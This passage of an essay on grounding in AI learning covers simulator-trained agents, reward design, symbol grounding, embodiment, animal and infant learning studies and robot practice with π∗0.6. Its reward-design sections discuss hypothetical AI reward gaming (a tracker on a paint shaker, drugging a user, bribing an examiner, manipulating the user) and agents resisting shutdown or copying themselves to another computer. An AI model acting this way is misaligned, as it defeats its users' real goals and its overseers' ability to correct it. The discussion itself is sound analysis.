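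The simulator-only agents still depended on real events, because the simulator had learned from recordings of what real environments did. Engineers similarly build flight simulators from measurements of real aircraft. The agent's action caused the simulator's response, but the simulator had learned how to respond from the consequences of other agents' actions. Silver and Sutton seem to accept this arrangement, since one of their examples of a grounded reward is a tensile strength measured in a materials simulator.

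A learned simulator becomes less trustworthy as the agent gets better at earning its rewards. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a shopping agent in a simulator and then replayed its actions in the real WebShop program. After 30 rounds of training, 37 of 1,024 attempts were false successes, in which the simulator reported a correct purchase but the program did not. After 75 rounds, there were 131. False failures, the opposite error, stayed between 8 and 12. An agent that maximises a simulator's reward also learns any behaviour the simulator wrongly rewards, and nothing inside the simulation can correct it.

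One false success can distort what a model learns from a whole group of attempts. Suppose a simulator marks 2 of 8 equally long attempts as successes, but only one really succeeded. GRPO gives both an advantage of +1.73. With correct rewards, the real success would get +2.65, and the false one would get −0.38, like the other failures. If the simulator wrongly marks all eight as successes, every advantage is zero and the error does no harm. Mao and colleagues found that 422 of 434 groups with an error had distorted advantages.

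After 150 rounds, an agent trained only in the simulator completed 56.5% of 200 test tasks, and one trained only in the real program completed 63.5%. Agents that started with 30 rounds in the real program and then trained on a mixture of the two completed between 64.5% and 68.5%. With 200 tasks, the advantage of mixing over purely real practice could easily be chance, but the best mixture's 12-point lead over pure simulation is less likely to be. In another comparison, taking only the rewards from the real program while still simulating the pages raised the agent's success rate from 51% to 60%. Real consequences at the end of each task can therefore compensate for a good deal of simulation before that point.

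*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that agents trained in a simulator did better at search tasks than agents trained with a live search engine, if the trainers deliberately added difficulties that are rare in real use. Agents even improved at real searches after practising in fictional worlds whose facts were all invented but consistent. Since they cannot have learned true facts about the world there, they must have learned how to search, much as Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned how to experiment. The simulator needed a detailed description of the starting situation, and without one it was less accurate and the training helped less.

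A simulator cannot supply a fact that neither its training data nor its instructions contain or imply. For example, if a shop changed its returns policy yesterday, an agent can practise in the simulator for a year without learning of the change.

### Real consequences that measure the wrong thing

A signal can depend entirely on what happened and still reward something nobody wanted. Suppose a fitness assistant earns reward for the steps recorded by its user's tracker. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) points out in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the assistant could do well by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. The assistant would have caused real movement, and the result would surprise the engineers, but the user would be no fitter.

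Silver and Sutton expect fixed rewards to go wrong in ways like this, and they hope to correct them by letting the user's feedback change how the reward combines different measurements. In the simplest case, the reward would be a weighted sum of the measurements:

$$r = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \cdots + w_n m_n$$

If the user complains of exhaustion, the reward might put less weight on steps and more on sleep. Silver and Sutton apply the same idea to the well-known example of an agent that turns all the Earth's resources into paperclips, arguing that people would show concern long before then and the reward would change. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", just as there is none when people set goals for one another.

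Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, but he expects this plan to fail, partly because an agent can game every available measurement. It could increase sleep by drugging the user, or improve the user's Spanish exam results by bribing the examiner. Byrnes calls the range of possible weights "a 100-dimensional snake pit", and if every set of weights leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing among them does not help. The user's satisfaction is also a measurement, and an agent could raise it by threatening or manipulating the user.

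He also argues that correction only works while the agent cannot prevent it. Engineers now train an agent, watch what it does, and switch it off and change the reward if they dislike the result. An agent that plans well enough would anticipate being switched off and plan around it. Even a good reward might not be enough, because the value function the agent uses to choose plans may be wrong about unfamiliar situations. If the agent plans to copy itself to another computer, correcting the value function after it has done so would be too late.

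Byrnes supports his claim about every possible reward with examples and a challenge to propose a better one, but he does not prove it. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, though nobody knows what it is. His examples also assume an agent with far more power than a present-day fitness assistant. If a weak assistant got hold of a paint shaker, the user would notice, complain and get the weights changed, as Silver and Sutton intend. But Silver and Sutton give no reason to think that this will keep working as agents become more capable. *Experience Is More Than Reward* adds that they do not explain which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when two conflict.

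Prejudged rewards have the advantage that a person can reject a harmful plan, such as one to drug the user, before it is carried out, whereas a grounded reward comes only after the harm. Because grounded rewards don't depend on an expert's prior approval, an agent can learn from them that the expert was mistaken, but it can also try things that the expert would rightly have forbidden.

### Whether the words mean anything to the model

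Even if feedback depends on real events, a model may not understand it. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in an AI system come to mean anything, and called this the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner could follow definitions forever without finding out what any word refers to. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) summarises the answer from Harnad and others, which is that the symbol "RED" gets its meaning from a connection to seeing red. "Grounding" here concerns what symbols refer to, while a grounded reward is one that depends on an outcome.

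The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how one person will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot give useful advice because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

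This has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour. Language models can give sensible advice about bears because their training text contains a lot about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two people's casual messages. Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". That claim is hard to refute, because one can always say that any test a model passes was not sensitive enough.

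The octopus's position also changes once it starts to send messages of its own. Suppose it suggests tying a sharp stone to a stick, and the islander replies that the knot slipped. The octopus has still never seen a stick, but it can now recommend a different knot because of what happened to one. A language model that runs code and reads the error message is in a similar position. This undermines the complaint that nothing connects their words to the world, though it doesn't prove that either of them understands the words.

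Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models already have referential grounding, a link between their symbols and things in the world. They distinguish this from other senses of grounding and consider it the one that matters for the problem. They think reference depends on having the right causal history. Roughly, if raters prefer true answers and training strengthens the internal states that lead to them, those states acquire the function of tracking facts. They consider models trained by RLHF especially good candidates for reference, and think that neither having a body nor being able to process images is necessary or sufficient for it.

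If they are right, a prejudged reward can give words a reference even though it is a poor guide to anything the raters don't know. A rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia provides a link to Canberra without going there. But the link is only as good as the raters' preferences. The shopping chatbot's training rewarded it for pleasing customers, so its internal states may have acquired the function of tracking what customers like to hear.

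Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately leave open whether language models understand language or have minds. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore asks why reference should be the central question if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that reference matters for truth and error. Unless "Canberra" in a model's output refers to the city, the sentence cannot be wrong about Canberra, and no feedback could correct it.

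Chalmers asks whether a being could think without ever having had senses. He starts with a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, about a man created floating in empty space, with his sight covered and his limbs apart, who would still know that he existed. Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" with no senses or mental images, which might prove that there are infinitely many primes. He argues that since we can conceive of such a being, it is possible unless something rules it out. He then considers theories that tie thought to the senses, the body, action or the environment, and says they are well supported only in versions that apply to some thoughts rather than all.

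A pure thinker could not fully grasp what red looks like or what dancing is, and it could not think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect it to him. Language would remove some of these limits. Somebody who has only read about Obama can refer to him, because a chain of other people's uses of the name connects the reader to him. Chalmers suggests that a being whose only contact with the world was text could refer to things in the same way, though it would have only a partial grasp of "red".

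Chalmers claims only that language models' lack of senses does not prove that they can't think. He is arguing about what is possible in principle, and he says little about how a being would become good at thinking. A pure thinker with a false theory of tides could refine it indefinitely without noticing that it didn't match the actual tides. To find out, it would need observations, or reports from someone who had made them.

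### Having something at stake

Even if a model understands that its program has crashed, the crash may not be bad for the model. The philosopher John Haugeland remarked in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He thought that understanding ordinary language requires caring about how things turn out, as a reader cares about the people in a story.

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed a way to build machines that might care what happens to them in "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the limits it needs to survive. They suggested making robots from soft materials that can be damaged, with sensors throughout. The robots' task would be to keep themselves in working order, so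 events would be good or bad for the robots themselves.

An engineer can write part of this as a reward. If $h_t$ is the charge in a robot's battery at step $t$ and $h^*$ is the ideal charge, the reward could be the reduction in the gap between them:

$$r_t = |h_t - h^*| - |h_{t+1} - h^*|$$

A robot with an ideal charge of 80% earns a reward of 20 when it charges from 30% to 50%. The formula would work just as well for an imaginary battery in a computer game. Ma and Narayanan reply to Damasio that survival is a hard, long-term goal in a changing world, and that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could require just as much intelligence. AlphaZero seems to support their argument, since it became better at Go than any human without being able to suffer from a defeat.

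But the formula leaves out what happens to an agent after it games its reward signal. An animal that fills its stomach with sawdust may feel less hungry, but it will still starve. A fitness assistant that attaches the tracker to a paint shaker collects the reward and suffers no harm afterwards. Real stakes therefore give an agent a reason not to game its own reward signal, at least where its survival is concerned.

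Giving an agent stakes of its own would not make it care about its user's fitness, and might make it harder to control. An agent with its own survival to protect would have another reason to resist being switched off, the behaviour that worries Byrnes. Stakes may make an agent more like an animal, but there is so far little evidence that they are necessary for competence. A test of competence cannot settle Haugeland's deeper claim that nothing can understand without caring.

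### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan defend their view that intelligence requires grounding but not a body by asking what each of their four conditions for intelligence needs:

- **Motivation** needs a way to tell good states from bad ones, and manipulating symbols cannot provide that by itself.
- **Prediction** needs no grounding at all, as language models show by predicting text so well.
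- **An understanding of causality** needs interaction with an environment that follows consistent rules.
- **Learning from experience** needs a source of value and a way to improve, and programs that play Go have both.

None of the four requires physical presence, so a body is not necessary under this definition. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the definition. When critics object that only a body can provide physical intuition, Ma and Narayanan answer that this may be true, but that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. Someone who thinks a generally intelligent agent should be able to learn to pack a suitcase will not accept that answer.

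The claim about causality also needs qualifying, because Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned from recordings alone how to investigate unfamiliar systems. They needed interaction only to use that skill. Ma and Narayanan, by contrast, think that a program without interaction could not generalise beyond its training.

Ma and Narayanan also use "grounded" more broadly than Silver and Sutton. They cite RLHF as an example of how a model can learn to tell better from worse through grounding, whereas Silver and Sutton regard human ratings as the standard case of an ungrounded reward. A model whose only feedback was raters' opinions might therefore count as grounded under Ma and Narayanan's usage but not under Silver and Sutton's.

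To show what intelligence without a body might look like, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online in a fixed time. It can write programs, keep notes and sell its work, and it tracks which methods earn the most. A human helper passes checks designed to keep out bots and does whatever else the model asks, but all the ideas come from the model. The model therefore still relies on a body, the helper's, whenever it needs one. It also has nothing at stake, since they assume that computing power costs practically nothing. If the model had to pay for its own computer and stopped running when the money ran out, it would have something like survival at stake without having a body of its own.

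*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, instead hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Its main reasons are that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that human abilities evolved gradually from those of other animals. The report also favours a broad definition of intelligence as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing world.

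The first reason is weaker than it sounds. Every agreed example also has cells and breathes oxygen, and all of them descend from a common ancestor, so they are closer to one case than to millions of independent ones. The definition favors animals, because a language model does not reproduce or keep itself alive, however many problems it can solve. The evolutionary argument is more helpful because it makes it plausible that human intelligence grew out of controlling a body, but it doesn't exclude other routes.

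Fellous and colleagues also suggest that a body may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to "actual" general intelligence. They don't offer a test to distinguish the two. A simulated calculator really does add, and mathematical ability is similar, since a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Kindness or fear might be more like a storm, which doesn't get anyone wet when it is simulated.

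The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they define embodiment differently. Ma and Narayanan define it as being present in physical space. For Fellous and colleagues, an embodied system can be physical, biological or simulated, as long as it acts on its surroundings, senses the results and keeps the same identity over time. A simulated robot learning to walk in a simulated forest is therefore embodied for Fellous and colleagues but not for Ma and Narayanan, though both papers allow that it might become intelligent. An agent like the one earning money online is a harder case, because it acts and gets feedback but has no limbs, even simulated ones. Fellous and colleagues say an embodied agent generally has a body with physical constraints, which would exclude it, while Ma and Narayanan think it could do almost anything its human helper can.

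## What bodily experience contributes in animals and people

Whether intelligence needs a body depends largely on how one defines "intelligence" and "body". Psychologists have tested the narrower question of what an animal learns by moving itself that it would not learn from the same sights if somebody else moved it.

### Kittens on a carousel

In "Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior" (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for three hours of light a day, which the kittens spent in pairs on a small carousel. One kitten walked around a central post in a harness. The other sat on the far side in a basket that a mechanism moved and turned to match the walker's movements. Both kittens saw much the same stripes go by, but only the walker's actions caused what it saw.

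Held and Hein then tested three reactions. A normal kitten stretches out its front paws when someone lowers it towards a table, and blinks when an object approaches its face. It also avoids the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far below the other. The walkers showed all three reactions. The passengers did not put out their paws or blink, and they stepped onto the deep side about as often as the shallow one. After two days of moving freely in a lighted room, they put out their paws normally and kept to the shallow side.

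In 1970 Hein and colleagues had each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. Each kitten later passed the tests when it used the eye it had walked with, but failed when it used the other. Weak legs or general timidity therefore can't explain the passengers' failure, since either would have affected the kitten whichever eye it used.

Boredom could still explain the result for the kittens carried in baskets, since a kitten with nothing to do may not look at much. Richard Walk and colleagues tested this in 1988 with kittens that could not walk about. Some watched toy cars race around a track, and others rode in a go-cart that they could start by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing interesting to look at did not. The go-cart kittens had some control over their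 movement, but the others learned just by watching cars they could not control. Attention therefore seems to have been enough for depth perception. It may also explain the one-eyed results, if a kitten looks less carefully while it is being carried.

Learning to guide a paw may require a different kind of experience. Kittens that grew up unable to see their own paws stretched them towards a surface but aimed badly. Watching toy cars probably would not have corrected their aim.

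Held found a similar effect in people who looked through a prism that shifted everything to one side. They learned to correct for the shift if they watched their own hand while moving it, but not if an experimenter moved it for them. Several later studies found no such difference, and some people adapted without moving at all. One explanation is that a person who sees their hand in one place and feels it in another already has evidence of the shift, whoever moved the hand.

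### Sticky mittens

Most babies first reach for things successfully at four to six months. In 2002 Amy Needham and colleagues gave three-month-olds an early start by putting Velcro mittens on them and setting out toys that stuck to the mittens. After practising for ten minutes a day for two weeks, these infants made seven reaches in a four-minute test, compared with five by infants who had not practised.

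*The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reviewed 17 later studies and found only weak evidence that the mittens improve reaching. In one of the main studies, infants in the mitten group increased the time they spent reaching and grasping from 12% to 30%, while infants whose parents moved the toys for them increased it from 5% to 12%. The mitten group gained more percentage points, but in both groups the time rose to about two and a half times its starting level. In another study, infants who practised with toys that did not stick reached more afterwards than infants whose toys did. *Learning from sticky mittens* (Needham, 2021) replied with clarifications and information from a new study that might resolve some of the conflicts.

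A larger test, *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* (Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned 96 Swedish infants to wear the mittens, to watch a parent move the blocks, or to have no training. The number of reaches rose from 83 to 124 in the mitten group, from 74 to 114 in the watching group and from 84 to 133 in the untrained group. Since the untrained infants improved as well, the increases apparently came from being two weeks older. However, the mitten group practised for only about 90 minutes in total, while ten minutes a day would have come to 140.

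There is better evidence that the mittens change how infants see other people's actions. In the usual test, an infant watches someone reach repeatedly for one of two toys until the infant loses interest. The toys then swap places. An infant who thinks of the reach as aimed at a particular toy should look longer when the person reaches for the other toy than when they reach for the same toy in its new place. Three-month-olds who had just spent 200 seconds with the mittens showed this pattern, unlike those without the practice. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies that found similar effects. But the benefit was narrow, and in one study it disappeared when the person reached for toys that the infant had not practised with.

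It is also unclear whether moving or seeing made the difference. *Exploring infant action processing* (2026) points out that an infant who reaches more also sees more reaching. I-LABS's *New research on babies' understanding of others' motor actions* reports that babies found other people's grasps harder to understand when researchers temporarily stopped the babies from using their own hands. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff takes this to mean that babies understand other people's actions by analogy with their own, but the restriction may simply have distracted them.

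Infants can understand some reaches without any practice. In five experiments, untrained infants expected people to reach efficiently, although the effect was larger in infants who had trained with mittens. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) likewise argues that infants can infer a person's goal before they have reached for anything themselves. Practice therefore seems to strengthen this understanding or make it easier to show, without being its only source.

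### Learning without a reward, and by watching

Rats can learn a maze without a food reward. In a 1930 experiment by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, hungry rats went through a maze with 14 choice points once a day. Rats that found food at the end each time made fewer and fewer wrong turns. Rats that never found food improved only a little. A third group found no food for ten days, then found it on the eleventh. The next day, they made about as few errors as the rats that had found food from the start.

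Tolman called this latent learning. The rats had been building a world model of the maze, and the food gave them a reason to use it. An agent trained by GRPO would have learned nothing in those ten days, since every attempt earned the same reward. Leaving the maze may itself have been a small reward, but that would not explain why performance improved so suddenly once there was food.

Tolman's rats walked through the maze, but in 1956 Harold McNamara, John Long and Edward Wike carried rats through a simple maze in a basket, with food at one end. These rats later chose the correct arm about as often as rats that had run through it, as long as they could see landmarks outside the maze. Like the kittens with the toy cars, they learned where things were without controlling how they got there, though they already knew how to walk.

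People can learn from what happens to someone else. Albert Bandura's "Influence of models' reinforcement contingencies on the acquisition of imitative responses" (1965) describes 66 nursery-school children who watched a film of an adult hitting and shouting at an inflatable doll. In one version somebody then rewarded the adult, in another somebody punished the adult, and in a third nothing further happened. When the children were left with a similar doll, those who had seen the punishment copied the fewest actions. Bandura then offered stickers and juice for every action a child could reproduce, and the difference between the groups disappeared.

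The children had evidently all learned what the adult did, and the punishment affected only whether they chose to do it. But they could already control their arms well enough to swing a mallet, so they only had to learn from the film which movements to make.

### Understanding movements one cannot make

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, found that people born with no arms or very short ones recognised, predicted and remembered arm movements as well as other people did across eight experiments. According to motor simulation theories, we understand other people's movements by silently imitating them, so these participants should have had trouble. They also shared a small illusion that researchers had taken as a sign of silent imitation, in which a moving arm seems slightly further along than it is, unless that position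 would be awkward for a real arm.

A larger follow-up by Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, found a limit. It compared eight such people with 27 controls. When an actress mimed actions such as playing the guitar, both groups needed about equally long clips to recognise them. The researchers then showed an actor as only 12 moving dots, most of them at the joints. Seven of the eight had legs, and they typically recognised 10 of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the controls, but did as well as the controls on leg actions (18 of 20 against 17). The eighth had neither arms nor legs and did worse than the controls on both.

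Being able to make a movement therefore seems to help when there is little to see, perhaps because silently imitating an unfamiliar pattern keeps it in memory for longer, but it isn't needed for ordinary viewing. These people all had bodily experience, and most had spent decades using their feet or partial hands. The study therefore concerns experience with one particular limb and doesn't show how a mind with no experience of movement would fare.

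### Knowing what things look like without seeing them

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could give a blind person an understanding of colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The table shows how closely the two groups' sortings agreed (1 is perfect agreement). It also shows how easily sighted people put each feature into words, measured by how consistently they chose the same words.

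| | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which is the easiest feature to describe. If they learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. Colour is hard to infer this way, because nothing about how sheep, swans and polar bears live suggests that they share a colour.

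Without sight, people can infer broad differences between animals but miss finer ones. When participants ranked animals by size, sighted individuals agreed with a standard ranking on 81% of comparisons and blind individuals on 50%. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports from the same research that both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows.

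Language models that learn only from text have no senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,400 words on the same scales that people had used. Some scales had no direct connection with the senses, such as how exciting a word is. Others measured how much one experiences something, such as a flower, by smelling it or by using one's torso. The researchers counted a model's ratings as a match unless they found evidence that those ratings resembled a person's less closely than two people's ratings resembled each other.

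| | Non-sensory scales matched (of 7) | Sensory scales matched (of 6) | Motor scales matched (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the four models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images, and Xu and colleagues found that these two resembled people more closely on visual features than the other two did. However, image training cannot fully explain GPT-4's lead, because Gemini did not match people on any of the sensory scales.

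These models are several generations old. Researchers have tested others since, and larger models tend to give more human-like ratings, so the gap has probably narrowed, but the figures for GPT-4 don't show by how much. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also describes a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings of other words. This training gave the model no new senses, so some of what it lacked must have been something people could supply in writing, unless it already had the knowledge and only needed to learn how to use the scale.

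The test also measures only how well a model predicts people's reports of their own experience. A model that misjudges how much people use their torsos when they deal with flowers may still give excellent advice on growing them. The weak motor scores are better evidence that written language leaves out much of what people know about moving. People rarely write down which muscles they use to pick up a cup, because readers don't need to be told.

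### Whether infants imitate

In his interview with Sutton, Patel suggested that children begin by imitating the people around them. Sutton replied, "How old are these kids? What about the first six months?" He said infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them a target for those movements. He also claimed that animals' basic learning processes are prediction and trial-and-error control, not imitation.

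The evidence on early movement mostly supports Sutton. Dupoux and colleagues note that children don't at first copy how adults get around, but roll and crawl before they walk. According to van den Berg and colleagues, toddlers learning to walk take more than 2,000 steps and fall 17 times an hour. Early babbling doesn't resemble the language a baby hears either, and children with hearing loss also babble.

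Researchers dispute whether newborns imitate. In 1977 Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants two to three weeks old stuck out their tongues at an adult who did the same. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported testing 106 infants four times between one and nine weeks of age. The infants were no more likely to stick out their tongues at an adult doing it than at several other sights. Meltzoff and others have criticised the study's methods. Vowels are a better example for Patel. Patricia Kuhl and Meltzoff found in 1996 that infants of three to five months made sounds closer to the vowel they had just heard.

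Children clearly imitate by their second year. In a 2002 study by György Gergely and colleagues, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of them later used their own foreheads, compared with 21% when she was holding a blanket around herself, presumably because the blanket gave her an obvious reason not to use her hands. Sutton's broader claim about animals is wrong for songbirds. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks until its own song resembles what it remembers.

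A young finch hears its target song from another bird, but has to find the throat movements that produce it by singing and listening to the result. Songbirds that go deaf before they practise never develop a normal song. A child learning to say "banana" also has to find the right movements. A language model in pretraining doesn't have to search in this way, because the writer's word is both the example and the exact output the model should have produced. Each side is therefore partly right, since children do imitate, but their imitation usually includes trial and error that pretraining leaves out.

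Henrich, whose account of seal hunting Patel put to Sutton, gives another example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon eat bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, separate out the liquid, and leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but enough poison could remain to cause harm after years of eating it. A cook who tried a shorter recipe would save hours of work every week and notice nothing wrong. Her own experience would therefore teach her to skip steps that protect her family's health, a mistake she would avoid by copying her mother faithfully.

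Children seem ready to copy steps even when they can't see the purpose. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a transparent box, using some steps that visibly achieved nothing. The chimpanzees left those steps out, and the children mostly repeated them. The chimpanzees' approach looks cleverer here, but it would be a bad way to learn to cook manioc, because some of the steps that remove its poison have no obvious purpose.

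Sutton may be right that cultural learning rests on an older ability to learn by trial and error, which people share with other mammals. Even so, much of the difference between what an engineer and a squirrel can do comes from cultural learning.

### What earlier lives hand down

Henrich argues that the long recipe could develop without anybody understanding it. Groups that happened to prepare manioc more thoroughly stayed healthier, and either others copied them or their descendants outnumbered the rest. The consequences still shaped the recipe, but they affected many people over many generations.

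Animals also inherit some abilities through evolution, as in Karpathy's example of the newborn zebra, but how much they inherit varies between species. Chicks less than a day old avoid the deep side of a visual cliff, whereas kittens do so only after weeks of visual experience.

Dupoux and colleagues want to copy this arrangement in machines with two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns during its own life. In the outer loop, a search over many lives improves the state in which each agent starts. If $\phi$ is the starting state, $L(\phi, e)$ is what the agent becomes after living through experience $e$, and $F$ measures how well it then does, the outer loop looks for

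$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[F\big(L(\phi, e)\big)\right]$$

What an agent learns in its lifetime affects $\phi$ only through $F$, not by being copied into it, so the outer loop favours starting states that make agents good at learning.

The common comparison between how children and language models learn should count evolution as well as the child's own learning. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read as much text as a model like GPT-3 trained on. A child learns to talk in a few years, which makes the model look very inefficient, but the child also benefits from hundreds of millions of years of selection.

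Even so, evolution can't have passed on a large store of facts. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or roughly 0.75 gigabytes, while the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model such as Chinchilla take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in "A critique of pure learning" (2019) that a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a human brain, so it must contain rules for wiring one up. A newborn inherits ways of learning and a few ready-made responses, and learns nearly all its facts later. Pretraining gives a model an enormous number of facts, along with whatever ways of learning it picks up from them.

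In that respect, pretraining is more like culture than evolution. The manioc recipe is now in books, so a language model can pass it on without anyone having to relearn it through poisoning.

But culture also preserves mistakes, particularly when the results of a practice are slow to appear or hard to see. Physicians bled their patients for about two thousand years and wrote a great deal about how to do it. A learner with only books could not have told from the writers' confidence that the manioc recipe was sound and that bleeding was useless for most diseases. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled early with those bled late, and found that the treatment did far less good than his colleagues believed.

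## How robots learn from physical outcomes, and how that differs from reward training on text

Evolution prepares a newborn zebra's brain for running. Robots inherit nothing like this, so many engineers now start with a model trained on pictures and text from the web. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Google's RT-2, which represented movements as tokens. This let a model already trained on web data learn to output movements much as it output words.

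Engineers often train such a model in three stages. It first learns from pictures and text, then imitates recordings of people steering robots by remote control, and finally practises on a robot. Only the last stage is embodied learning, because the model does not control its own movements in the first two.

### How π∗0.6 practises

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence took one model through all three stages. The company started with Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters already trained on images and text, and added a network of 860 million parameters to generate movements. The combined model learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot, and from more web material. It then imitated further demonstrations of each task the company wanted it to master.

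For the practice stage, the robot had two arms with grippers, a camera between the arms and another on each wrist. It folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes. The company recorded the camera images, the positions of the joints and grippers, and the commands the robot issued 50 times a second. A person judged whether each attempt had succeeded. In some attempts, a person also watched and took over when the robot went wrong.

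Like the corrections in DAgger, these show the robot what to do after its own mistakes. Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone are enough, because a person taking over from the robot disrupts the task, and even an expert can't easily show a robot how to do the same thing slightly faster. They therefore use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and rewards to improve speed and fine detail.

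### Labelling good and bad actions

An attempt can last ten minutes, but a person labels it only as a success or a failure. This makes it hard to tell which action caused the result, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert a portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) into the machine because it picked the portafilter up the wrong way earlier.

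To find such mistakes, the company trained a value function, a separate network that estimates from the camera images how far the robot is from success. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for the last step of a successful attempt, and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. The value is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left, and it is lower still when failure is likely. The advantage of an action compares the next 50 steps, about one second, with what the value function expected:

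$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose the value function estimates that 3,000 steps remain, and one second (50 steps) later it estimates 2,900. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50. If the robot had fumbled and the estimate had risen to 3,100, the advantage would have been −150. So a bad grasp can get a low score straight away, provided the value function has learned from earlier attempts that such grasps end badly.

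The system then converts these scores into text labels. For most tasks, it labels about 40% of the actions from practice "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, it labels only about 10% of the actions positive. It always labels human corrections positive. The model learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is working, the engineers always supply the positive label.

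Suppose that in earlier attempts the robot grasped the portafilter squarely 30% of the time and awkwardly 70% of the time. If 80% of the square grasps and 20% of the awkward ones have positive labels, a model that has learned this pattern will, when given the positive label, grasp it squarely with probability

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$$

A new round of attempts with this policy then provides better data for the next round of labels.

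GRPO, by contrast, directly raises or lowers the probability of each token. This is harder to do with a robot's movements, because the network that generates them has no simple formula for the probability of each one. Amin and colleagues applied two standard reinforcement learning methods to the same T-shirt data, but had difficulty using either to improve on the model that had only imitated demonstrations of the task.

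### What practice added

The table compares the robot's performance after practice with its performance after imitating demonstrations of the same task. Throughput is the number of successful attempts per hour, so it reflects both speed and reliability.

| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections | Throughput up by about 50% |
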